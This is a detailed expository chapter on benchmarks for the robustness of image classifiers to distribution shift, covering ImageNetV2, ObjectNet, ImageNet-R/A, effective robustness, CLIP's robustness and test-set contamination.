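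The score is ordinary accuracy, and every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy well:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%.$$

As models improved, they gained slightly more than one point of accuracy on the new photographs for each point they gained on the old ones. If years of tuning on the old photographs had caused the drop, the latest models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they tested this by drawing two more sets from the same pool.

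| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The labels in all three sets had been checked, but average accuracy varied by almost fourteen points across them. That is about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks since AlexNet, excluding SqueezeNet.

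This sensitivity makes the matching step critical, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a fault in it in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. They explained it with two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few of the fair ones will come up heads each time and look like trick coins until they are flipped more. Selection frequencies based on ten workers are affected by the same kind of luck. The Flickr pool held many doubtful images, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs, so a Flickr image that seven out of ten workers selected was more likely to owe its score to luck than an ImageNet image with the same score.

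In a simplified model of the process, Engstrom and colleagues showed that matching with $n$ workers per image produces a mixture,

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{Flickr}}(s),$$

where $p_{\text{ImageNet}}$ and $p_{\text{Flickr}}$ are the distributions of the true selection frequency $s$ in the original test set and in the unfiltered pool, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the shape of the pool's distribution. With their illustrative values of $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 29% of the mixture comes from the unfiltered pool. More workers reduce that share but never bring it to zero.

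Engstrom and colleagues then collected forty new judgements for each image. Workers selected the original photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Adjusting for the difference in selection rates reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7, and modelling the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. The same problem appeared in the original data, where repeating the matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the drop from 12 points to 14.

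The 3.6 figure is an estimate from a fitted model, and Engstrom and colleagues suspected that differences between individual workers might explain more of the drop. Their correction also lowers the slope of the line to 1.01, so it is no longer clear that better models lose less, though there is still no sign of overfitting. The correction does not show that the labels are wrong, nor does it change how well the models do on these images. Taori and colleagues, who kept ImageNetV2 in their testbed, cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on the old and new photographs. ImageNetV2 is therefore still a fair test on slightly harder images, but a faithful repetition of ImageNet would not have produced most of the original drop.

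### Collecting to a specification: ObjectNet and ImageNet-R

People choose which photographs to share on Flickr, so chairs in those photographs tend to be upright and in rooms where one expects chairs. A classifier can exploit such regularities. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove them in *ObjectNet* by having people take new photographs to set instructions.

Workers used a phone app that named an object without showing an example, to avoid steering them towards a typical one. The app then assigned one of four kinds of room, one of three camera angles and one of fifty rotations. A box drawn over the camera image showed the required pose. Barbu and colleagues chose the room, angle and rotation at random, so a teapot might end up on its side in a bedroom.

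A total of 5,982 workers submitted 95,824 photographs. Checkers reviewed each one by hand and kept 50,000. Almost a quarter of the submissions were photographs of screens, taken by workers who did not have the object. The checkers rejected only clear violations, because a stricter rule would have favoured images that people find easy. The final set covers 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

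On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six well-known networks scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet. In a small pilot with seven people, human accuracy was around 95%. A ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for the room, 20 for the rotation and 15 for the viewpoint. Retraining its last layer on eight ObjectNet images per class raised its accuracy only from 29% to 39%, whereas the same number of examples had typically added about 37 points on eleven other datasets. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the varied conditions rather than from a quirk of the photographs that a network could quickly learn.

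Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many scenes contain several objects, while the networks had learned from pictures that mostly show one. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxes alone. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole scenes, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Borji also found some wrong labels, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray, and easily confused categories, such as bath towels and bed sheets.

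Barbu and colleagues had not released their code, and Borji's networks did worse on whole scenes than theirs had. Measured against the published results, the boxes recovered about 10 to 15 points of the loss. Borji estimated that even adding the full 30 points to those results would leave a gap of at least 15 points. He still considered ObjectNet a valuable test. Taori and colleagues noted his doubts about the labels and kept the dataset for the same reason. A box also locates the object for the network, whereas the ImageNet scores in the comparison came from whole images. The box results therefore separate the difficulty of finding an object from that of naming it, but they do not show that the original drop was a mistake.

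ImageNet-R varies the style of the image and controls the rest much more loosely. ImageNet's makers had told their workers to exclude drawings and paintings, so Hendrycks and colleagues searched for such images, mainly on Flickr, by combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami" and "tattoo". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the correct images, and graduate students checked that each had exactly one correct label. The finished set has 30,000 images in 200 classes. The team chose the classes partly by how often artists depict them, since images of strawberries, for example, were easier to find than images of radiators.

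The score is again ordinary accuracy, and ResNet-50's was 56 points lower than on photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues also added the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, after removing mirrored duplicates, all-black pictures and an incorrectly collected "pirate ship" class. Nobody fixed the mix of styles in advance, so the overall score depends on which kinds of art were easy to find.

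### Keeping what a model gets wrong: ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used a classifier to select unaltered photographs. They downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify wildlife. They then ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each image, and discarded the image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. The researchers allowed each confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, at most fifteen times so that the test wouldn't consist of one repeated mistake. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear images that showed only one class.

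The filter cut the 81,413 downloaded dragonfly images to 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions cut those to 1,452. The students chose 80 of the remaining images. The finished set has 7,500 images.

A newly trained ResNet-50 recognised 2.2% of the images in ImageNet-A, although ordinary classifiers reach about 90% on the usual photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated their graduate students' accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90% too. The filter had kept only pictures that another model misclassified. It discarded 89% of the dragonfly pictures, most of them presumably easy for a network like ResNet-50, so the 2.2% does not mean that the network fails on nearly all dragonflies in the wild.

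Filtering against a model leaves a sharp bend in the results. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary photographs. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among stronger models, each additional percentage point on ordinary photographs came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On sets built without such a filter, accuracy dropped less at first, but later models closed the gap slowly. Taori and colleagues saw the same pattern in SWAG, a filtered text test of common sense. When SWAG came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. They concluded that filtering against a model may produce images or texts that are hard only for the models of the day.

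But Hendrycks and colleagues found that their images also fooled networks that had played no part in the filtering. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, and a vision Transformer, which has a quite different design, scored 28%. The images expose weaknesses that many networks share, but they are especially hard for ResNet-50 and anything weaker. This matters for judging training methods, because the paper's finding that data augmentation raised accuracy to 7.3% at best came from tests on a ResNet-50, the architecture used to filter the images.

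### Drawing on deployment settings: WILDS

The other sets start from ImageNet's classes and test for things that might go wrong. Koh and colleagues started instead from tasks where the data already come from different places. For example, their tests on tumour slides and wildlife photographs use images from hospitals and cameras that supplied no training images. A user would actually meet these shifts, but their causes are harder to separate because a new hospital can differ in its patients, staining and scanner all at once. Correct labels are also harder to get, since a tumour label needs a pathologist's judgement, while almost anyone can confirm that a picture shows a teapot.

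Scores measure different things in different tasks, from accuracy in the worst region to an average over species. Simply comparing scores on old and new places would also mix the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the new places, since pictures from a badly placed camera are difficult even for a model trained on them. The sixteen-point difference on the satellite images is a better estimate of the harm done by the shift, because both models were tested on the same images and only one had trained on similar ones.

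### What a test set needs from a model

Apart from the weighting in particular benchmarks, all these scores rest on one calculation. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the accuracy of a model $f$ is

$$\mathrm{acc}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

the share of images on which its answer matches the label. The calculation uses only the model's answers. It makes no difference what the model's features look like, what loss its makers minimised or whether it is a neural network at all. Even mCE only adds AlexNet's error rates, which are fixed numbers that anyone can reuse. Training methods such as CORAL and Group DRO ask for much more, including domain or group labels on the training data.

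Recht and colleagues used this freedom from the start. One of the models they tested on ImageNetV2 was based on Fisher vectors, a technique from before convolutional networks became dominant. Its accuracy fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, about as much as the networks' did. CLIP came later and has no fixed list of classes, but researchers can turn each class name into a short caption and count the best-matching caption as its answer. Basart (2021), a co-author of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, reported in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that other researchers were already using the sets to measure their own progress. WILDS is slightly more demanding, since a model must first learn tasks such as spotting tumours, but it too can score a model trained in any way.

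The test images must also be unfamiliar to the model, and the formula cannot be used to check this. Barbu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They prohibited training on ObjectNet and put a one-pixel red border around every image so that people could search for copies in training data. The border helps people find copies of the test images, but not other pictures of the same kind.

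## Measuring robustness apart from accuracy, and what it showed about pretraining

Papers that proposed a training method typically reported higher accuracy on a robustness test. But the model may only have become better at recognising objects in general, so Taori and colleagues wanted researchers to account for standard accuracy first.

They made the point with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on a standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. Ranking them by accuracy under shift puts the second model ahead by one point. But its accuracy drops fourteen points under the shift, while the first model's drops five, so it seems wrong to call the second model more robust.

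Ranking models by the size of their drop in accuracy does not work either. On ImageNetV2, for example, the drop shrank slightly as models improved, even when nobody had tried to make them more robust. To judge a model's drop, one needs to know how much an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would lose.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues estimated this from 78 standard models, which people had trained on the usual ImageNet data with no special concern for robustness. They plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$, against its accuracy on the standard one, $\mathrm{acc}_1$, after converting both with the logit function,

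$$\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% counts for far more than the step from 50% to 51%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best straight-line fit. If the line has slope $w$ and intercept $b$, the accuracy one should expect under shift from a model with standard accuracy $x$ is

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big).$$

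Effective robustness is whatever a model $f$ achieves beyond that:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the line for some shift is $\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) - 0.6$. A model with 76% standard accuracy has a logit of 1.15. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.55, or an expected accuracy of 63.5% on the shifted images. If the model reaches 70%, its $\rho$ is 6.5 points. On the same line, the 80% model from the hypothetical pair should reach 68.7% and the 90% model 83.2%. Their effective robustness is about +6 and −7 points, respectively, which matches the intuition that the first is more robust.

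Ruining a model can also raise $\rho$. An ordinary model on the invented line has accuracies of 76% and 63.5%. If we replace half its answers with random guesses among a thousand classes, its accuracies fall to about 38% and 31.8%. But the line predicts only 25.2% for a model with 38% standard accuracy, so the half-random model has a $\rho$ of 6.6 points, as much as the good model in the previous paragraph.

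Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness. If $f'$ is a model with a robustness intervention and $f$ is the same model without it, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

For the half-random model, $\tau$ is about −32 points. A useful intervention has to make both $\rho$ and $\tau$ positive.

The second condition matters for real methods too. On one set of video frames, where a model's score depends on its worst answer among nearly identical frames, adversarially trained models had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points, but the average $\tau$ for ResNet-50s was −8.5. Adversarial training made the networks steadier from frame to frame but lowered their accuracy so much that the plain networks still did better on the shifted test.

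### What 204 models showed

With these measures, Taori and colleagues compared 204 models under 213 conditions, using about a billion predictions. Among the standard models, the line explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Differences in architecture, which the field had focused on for years, moved models along the line but rarely off it.

Most of the 86 models with robustness interventions were close to the line as well. A ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 58% on corrupted images, compared with 42% for a plain ResNet-50. But its $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 was −0.08 points, so it did almost exactly as well there as its standard accuracy predicted. Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with average accuracy on corrupted images, and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial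 attacks.

The results were different for renditions, which Taori and colleagues cover mostly in an appendix. On ImageNet-R, the same augmented ResNet-50 had a $\rho$ of 10.2 points. Among interventions other than adversarial training, robustness to corruptions correlated fairly closely with robustness to renditions (0.76). One adversarially trained network with extra layers for removing noise had a $\rho$ of 22.7 and a $\tau$ of 5.7, improving on both measures. Their overall conclusion that current interventions offer "little to no improvement" on natural shifts therefore describes the results on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet well but those on ImageNet-R poorly.

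Only training on larger and more diverse data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a $\rho$ of 2.1 points, and the best network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5. In the best case, extra data reduced a drop of 8.6 points to 7.5. Extra data did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had a $\rho$ of −0.23.

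To test whether the amount of training data alone affected robustness, Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the same line. Removing whole classes from the training data had no effect on robustness either.

A thousand times more data had not come close to closing the gaps, so they predicted that robustness on real data would "likely require new algorithmic ideas" and a better understanding of how training data affect robustness. Less than a year later, a model trained on 400 million images, fewer than the Instagram networks had used, closed much of the gap.

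### How general the line is

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar trends outside ImageNet, on variants of CIFAR-10 (a dataset of very small images in ten categories), a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose, and the satellite and wildlife images from WILDS. The trends held across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and lengths of training. They were also tighter than existing theory gave reason to expect, since that theory mostly provides worst-case bounds.

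The correlation was weaker on some of the artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and on the tumour slides from WILDS. Miller and colleagues proposed a simple model with normally distributed data, in which the strength of the correlation between the two accuracies depends partly on how a shift changes the data's covariance.

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) later looked at where the trend fails, partly by testing networks with a large share of their weights removed. When they changed the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, standard accuracy explained roughly 90% or more of the differences between these networks. When they added Gaussian noise, it explained between 10% and 47%, depending on how they chose which weights to remove. They also tried several other model properties as predictors, including sensitivity to changes in an image's frequency content, but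 none was consistently the best. Before using effective robustness on a new shift, researchers therefore need to check that ordinary models fall on a line, because otherwise there is no sensible $\beta$ to subtract.

Where the linear trend between accuracy on the original test data and accuracy on new data holds, it is useful for more than comparing training methods. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that the rate at which pairs of networks agree also follows a linear trend. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data.

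### CLIP

CLIP was an awkward case for effective robustness, a measure built around ImageNet training, because CLIP could classify ImageNet photographs "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. But the measure needs only two accuracies and a baseline, so Radford and colleagues could apply it unchanged in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

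"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, tested models on seven natural distribution shifts, mostly from Taori's testbed. An ordinary ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these as on the ImageNet validation set. The best zero-shot CLIP model was about as accurate as the ResNet-101 on ImageNet but far more accurate on the shifted sets. The CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%, which would turn a forty-point drop into a ten-point one.

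A small part of CLIP's effective robustness came from how the tests treat class names. Two of the video sets use broader categories than ImageNet, so a network restricted to ImageNet's thousand classes has to recognise a person, for example, through the classes for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. CLIP can use the label "person" directly. Giving it each dataset's own class names raised its average effective robustness by five points, with nearly all of the gain on a few datasets. Being able to choose class names is convenient for users, but this gain is not evidence that CLIP copes better with unfamiliar images.

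In the most informative experiment, Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image features fixed and fitted a simple classifier to them using ImageNet's labelled training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 85.4%, a gain of 9.2 points and roughly as much as the field had gained in three years, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. Accuracy improved on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet itself, but fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. It barely changed on the two video sets.

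This would have looked like a large improvement on ImageNet alone. Radford and colleagues wondered whether the classifier had learned correlations that hold only in ImageNet, but said they had no confident answer. They also varied the number of labelled examples per class. With sixteen, the fitted classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust, and its robustness advantage over older models shrank further as the number of examples increased.

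This result may also explain why Taori and colleagues had found extra data so disappointing. Researchers usually released and studied large pretrained models only after fine-tuning them on ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues fitted CLIP to ImageNet, its effective robustness fell to about the level of the best earlier models. The Instagram networks might also have looked more robust if tested without fine-tuning, and Radford and colleagues encouraged their makers to try this. Researchers later developed ways to fine-tune models that lose less robustness.

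### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, and the obvious guess was that language had made it more robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the use of captions during training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption rather than another.

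They dismissed size on existing evidence, since training on random fractions of a dataset had moved models along the line but not above it.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and their original text. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they traced the images back and recovered titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained a CLIP model on the images with text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with labels. Both fell on roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. They then gave their CLIP model the text half of OpenAI's model, which had already learned from all 400 million captions. This raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

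The second step shows why controlling for accuracy was useful. Raw scores under distribution shift alone would have made the borrowed text encoder look like a source of robustness.

Fang and colleagues then did the reverse and removed the language from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They took a network that had learned from the pictures alone and fine-tuned it as a plain classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The only language processing was the search for these class names.

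| Trained on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images only, then class labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The classifier came within about two points of CLIP on ImageNet, and its effective robustness was similar.

Prompts mattered only for accuracy. In more than a hundred trials, some with random words around the class name, certain prompts raised $\rho$, but always by lowering standard accuracy, and by no more than mixing in random guesses would have. Several methods that use a contrastive loss, or something close to it, had little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.

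That left the choice of training images as the explanation. The argument is partly by elimination, but there is also direct evidence, since switching from ImageNet to YFCC raised effective robustness with or without captions. Captions still mattered indirectly because they let researchers assemble a varied training set without paying anyone to label it.

One reason for caution is that the models trained on recovered captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, or about 50% when the captions were simple templates containing the class name. Comparing them with OpenAI's much better models therefore assumes that the line holds across a wide range of accuracy. Another is that "the training distribution" is a broad answer. It could mean that training on varied data gives a model some general ability, or just that the web contains many of the things found in the test sets. Later studies of contamination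 examined the second possibility.

Radford and colleagues had already found some evidence for the less flattering reading. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, worse than a simple statistical model working on raw pixels. They searched the training data and found almost no similar images. They wrote that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem" of brittle generalization, and called it naive to hope that a large enough dataset would make everything familiar.

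### Robust compared with what?

The baseline $\beta$ comes from models trained on ImageNet and uses their ImageNet accuracy to predict their accuracy on other test sets. ImageNet accuracy is in-distribution accuracy for those models, but not for zero-shot CLIP, which was trained on other images.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues showed that the choice of standard test set can change which models look more robust. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Ludwig Schmidt, had helped devise the original measure. The team compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the standard test set, the YFCC models were generally above the ImageNet models' line and so looked more robust. When the team used a standard test set built from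 YFCC instead, the ImageNet models usually looked more robust.

The reversal happens because a model does relatively badly on a "standard" test that doesn't match its training data. The low standard score lowers the score expected on the shifted test, which the model then exceeds without doing anything remarkable.

Shi and colleagues' remedy was to use both standard test sets at once. Instead of a line, they fitted a plane:

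$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two standard sets. They did this for YFCC and again for LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web. The averages below cover ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| Effective robustness (points) | Predicted from ImageNet accuracy alone | Predicted from both accuracies |
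|---|---|---|
| CLIP models trained on YFCC | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| CLIP models trained on LAION | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Ready-made CLIP models, YFCC | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Ready-made CLIP models, LAION | 22.6 | 1.3 |

The zero in the second row is less striking because Shi and colleagues included those models when they fitted the plane. The ready-made models are a better check because the fit didn't include them. Their advantage mostly disappears too, though 7.5 points remain for the LAION models on ImageNet-R.

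A user who replaces an ImageNet classifier with CLIP still gets far better results on drawings, and Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the training images are responsible holds. But on Shi and colleagues' account, CLIP does about as well on drawings as its accuracy on ordinary web photographs would predict, so it has not acquired any special ability to go beyond its training data. The fitted classifier's 9.2-point gain on ImageNet is consistent with this account. Zero-shot CLIP had not learned ImageNet's peculiarities, so its ImageNet score was a poor guide to how well it recognised objects.

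Someone choosing between two finished models can reasonably keep ImageNet as the common reference, but testing whether a training method helps models generalise requires allowing for what each model was trained on. This is possible only if the training data of every model in the comparison is known, which excludes OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training set the company has not released, and any other model with private data. Shi and colleagues also assumed that their two standard sets are close to each other compared with the shifted ones. This is plausible for photographs from Flickr and the web, but gets harder to defend the more the training sets differ.

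### When the line itself is a warning

A more basic objection concerns the test sets on which the line appears. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes a network trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The network had learned to look for the tube, so it would miss the patients nobody had yet diagnosed.

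Such a cue is called a spurious correlation because it helps on data like the training data but does harm elsewhere. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the line. If relying on spurious cues really lowered accuracy under a benchmark's shift, the models that relied on them most would gain standard accuracy and lose accuracy under shift, so the two accuracies should not rise together.

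Suppose that signs in the lung tissue give the right diagnosis 80% of the time in every hospital, while the tube gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time in the training hospital. One model uses the tissue and another uses the tube. In a second hospital, the tube is right 85% of the time, so the tube model scores higher in both. Its reliance on the tube becomes apparent only in a third hospital, where doctors take the X-ray before treating anyone and the tube is right half the time. The tube model scores 50% there and the tissue model scores 80%, so the model with higher standard accuracy has lower accuracy under shift.

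Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift exposes such reliance, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They then examined leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They call such datasets misspecified, meaning that they do not contain the problem researchers use them to study.

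If they are right, the poor results of IRM and similar methods need to be reexamined. Those methods give up some standard accuracy to ignore unstable cues. On a benchmark where the cues stay useful, ignoring them only lowers accuracy, so plain training will score higher. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) supports this with text experiments that planted misleading cues in three datasets, using three mechanisms, and reversed the cues at test time. On the reversed data, IRM beat plain training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, though it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data.

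But this is a very favourable test, since the cue is planted and then completely inverted. IRM had also worked on Colored MNIST, given the right settings, and nobody doubted that it could help when its assumption held. The dispute is over how often real shifts turn a helpful cue into a harmful one. The satellite and wildlife data suggest that many don't. The chest tube example shows that some do, in a setting where mistakes are serious, but we can't work out the proportion from these examples.

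An average over a whole test set may also hide failures of the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of images on which the trend breaks down, and found groups that also made sense to a human observer. Because the search was designed to find failures, its results don't show that such groups are common, but they do show that a linear trend across the whole set can coexist with failures in parts of it. The trend can also reverse without a deliberately built test. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated.

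Methods for estimating accuracy without labels have a similar problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared these methods, found that they failed on datasets whose groups involve a strong spurious correlation. They worked again when the researchers divided the data into groups without a strong one.

This limits what effective robustness can measure. It depends on a linear trend between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on the shifted one, and where that trend holds, the benchmark probably isn't testing for spurious cues. A model that had learned to ignore chest tubes would not score higher for it. Still, "misspecified" is too strong a word for these test sets in general. A network can lose forty points on ObjectNet while staying on the trend line, and the loss is real whatever the reason for it. The criticism applies when someone takes success on such a set as evidence that a model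 does not rely on misleading cues.

### Did the measurements change anything?

Robustness benchmarks changed some conclusions about pretraining. Without controlling for standard accuracy, Fang and colleagues could not have separated what captions did for accuracy from what the images did for robustness. If the caption-trained models had been more robust than their standard accuracy predicted, the sensible advice would have been to work on language supervision. They weren't, so the paper recommended more work on dataset design.

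Researchers have also kept applying the rule to newer models. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which images change gradually, found that larger networks lost less accuracy than smaller ones. When it controlled for standard accuracy within one family of networks, size no longer helped, and the remaining correlation between size and robustness was −0.36. Five years earlier, Taori and colleagues had similarly found that most of the apparent robustness of different architectures came from their standard accuracy.

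Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, used effective robustness to sort models into more and less robust ones, then looked inside them for differences. Many of the robust CLIP models had a few features with values far above the average, while none of the non-robust models did. They knew of Shi and colleagues' result but kept ImageNet as the baseline because the differences they wanted to explain appear with that baseline. A cruder measure, the share of its ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps under shift, led to similar conclusions, so the exact formula mattered less in this case than reporting standard and shifted accuracy together.

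Adoption has been uneven, though. Crabbé and colleagues note that papers on invariant learning often report just the two accuracies, without a baseline. The measurements also seem to have had little influence on the largest decision, to train on captioned images from the web. Radford and colleagues asked whether the approach that had succeeded for language models trained on web text would work for vision, and they used Taori's line to describe what they had built.

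## How web-scale training data weakened the old test sets

CLIP's scores on sketches and renditions are evidence of generalization only if such images were new to it. When nearly everyone trained on ImageNet, the makers of test sets could assume they were new, because ImageNet's makers had excluded drawings and paintings. CLIP's training images came from the web, where nobody had applied such a rule, so they may have included sketches and renditions.

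A test set is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set, so ImageNet-Sketch can stop being out-of-distribution when the training data changes, even if its own images stay the same.

Training on web data can also leave a model weak on an easy test set. MNIST's handwritten digits are among the easiest data in machine learning, but CLIP saw almost no images like them in training. Its 88% accuracy was lower than that of a logistic regression on the raw pixels, although the regression had the advantage of training on MNIST's own examples. CLIP did well on digitally rendered text, which is common on the web, so its trouble was with images like MNIST's rather than with reading in general. MNIST was therefore an out-of-distribution test for this web-trained model, whereas some test sets intended to be out-of-distribution may no longer be.

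A model can be familiar with the test images themselves or with their style. In sample contamination, the training data contain the test images or near-copies of them. In domain contamination, the training data contain other images in the same style, such as a sketch of a cat when the test image is a sketch of a dog.

### Copies of the test images

CLIP's developers ran a duplicate detector on 35 evaluation datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2% with the training data. Leaving out the duplicates changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and the largest estimated benefit from duplicates was 0.6 points. They found no duplicates for ObjectNet, whose photographs were newer than the training data. Memorised test images therefore explain very little of CLIP's accuracy, but the check did not cover training images that resembled the test images without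 duplicating them.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed such images and retrained CLIP, using the open collection LAION-400M in place of CLIP's private training data. They measured the similarity of two images, $s(x,t)$, as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings from an existing CLIP model, so identical images score 1.

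By this measure, 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data, correctly classifying about 35% of those with no close match and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This does not show that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, since a common object drawn in the usual way may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web.

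The retraining experiment tests the cause more directly. For each test image $t$, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every LAION image $x$ that was more similar to $t$ than that:

$$s(x,t) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(z,t).$$

The researchers started with a version of LAION without internal duplicates, about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They then deleted web images until those left were no closer to any test image than ImageNet was. This removed far more than copies. They repeated the procedure for each test set.

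| Test set | Images removed (millions) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.3 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 | 44.0 | 43.7 |

A model trained only on ImageNet that matches CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs should reach about 14% on the sketches, but CLIP still reached 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training images highly similar to the test images help but explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

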